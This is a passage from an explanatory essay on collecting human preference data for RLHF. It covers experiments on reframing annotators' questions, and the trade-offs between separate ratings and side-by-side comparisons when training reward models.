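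Another option is to get people to answer in the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching a goal. People compared two short paths. One path might collect more points while the other makes better progress toward the goal. Someone who judges paths by the points collected so far will then choose differently from someone who judges them by the quality of the decisions, even if both want the highest final score. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule can therefore misread consistent answers.

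Replacing the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about immediate outcomes or about decision-making had small effects, and only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was significant. Each group had nine people. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved people significantly toward a rule the researchers had not intended. Training people to apply a particular rule worked much better within the same game, but people who learned to add up the points on each path still produced comparatively poor reward models.

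The researchers had taught everyone how the game was scored, so they could check the learned reward against the real one. They couldn't do this if people were judging a chatbot by their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, but if people form their preferences while answering, the training may change those too. A developer could train annotators until their ratings agree with their comparisons and still not know whether the resulting ranking is good.

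The case for changing the question is strongest when the new version gives people information they lacked, as when Hsee told participants the usual range of distortion for CD changers. Developers could similarly show raters examples of poor, typical and excellent responses before asking them to rate a new one.

### Choosing the kind of answer closest to use

The data cannot determine which ranking to optimize, so a developer could start from how it will use the scores. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering data with models trained on ratings, because a filter needs a fixed threshold. For RLHF they favor models trained on comparisons, mainly because the best of these were slightly more accurate. A developer deciding which of several faults to fix first needs some measure of preference strength, which could come from prices or from choices between packages of improvements.

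Most chatbot users see one response at a time, so by Hsee and Zhang's reasoning, separate ratings should better predict how satisfied they will be. Comparisons may exaggerate differences in length or polish that users would never notice. But comparisons may be better for judging accuracy, because a second response can reveal a false statement to an annotator that users might miss.

A developer could therefore ask for separate ratings of tone and side-by-side judgments of accuracy, and train a score for each. This avoids averaging two conflicting rankings of the same quality. To train a chatbot on both scores, the developer must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a better tone. People's answers may again depend on whether they choose between responses or put a price on the difference.
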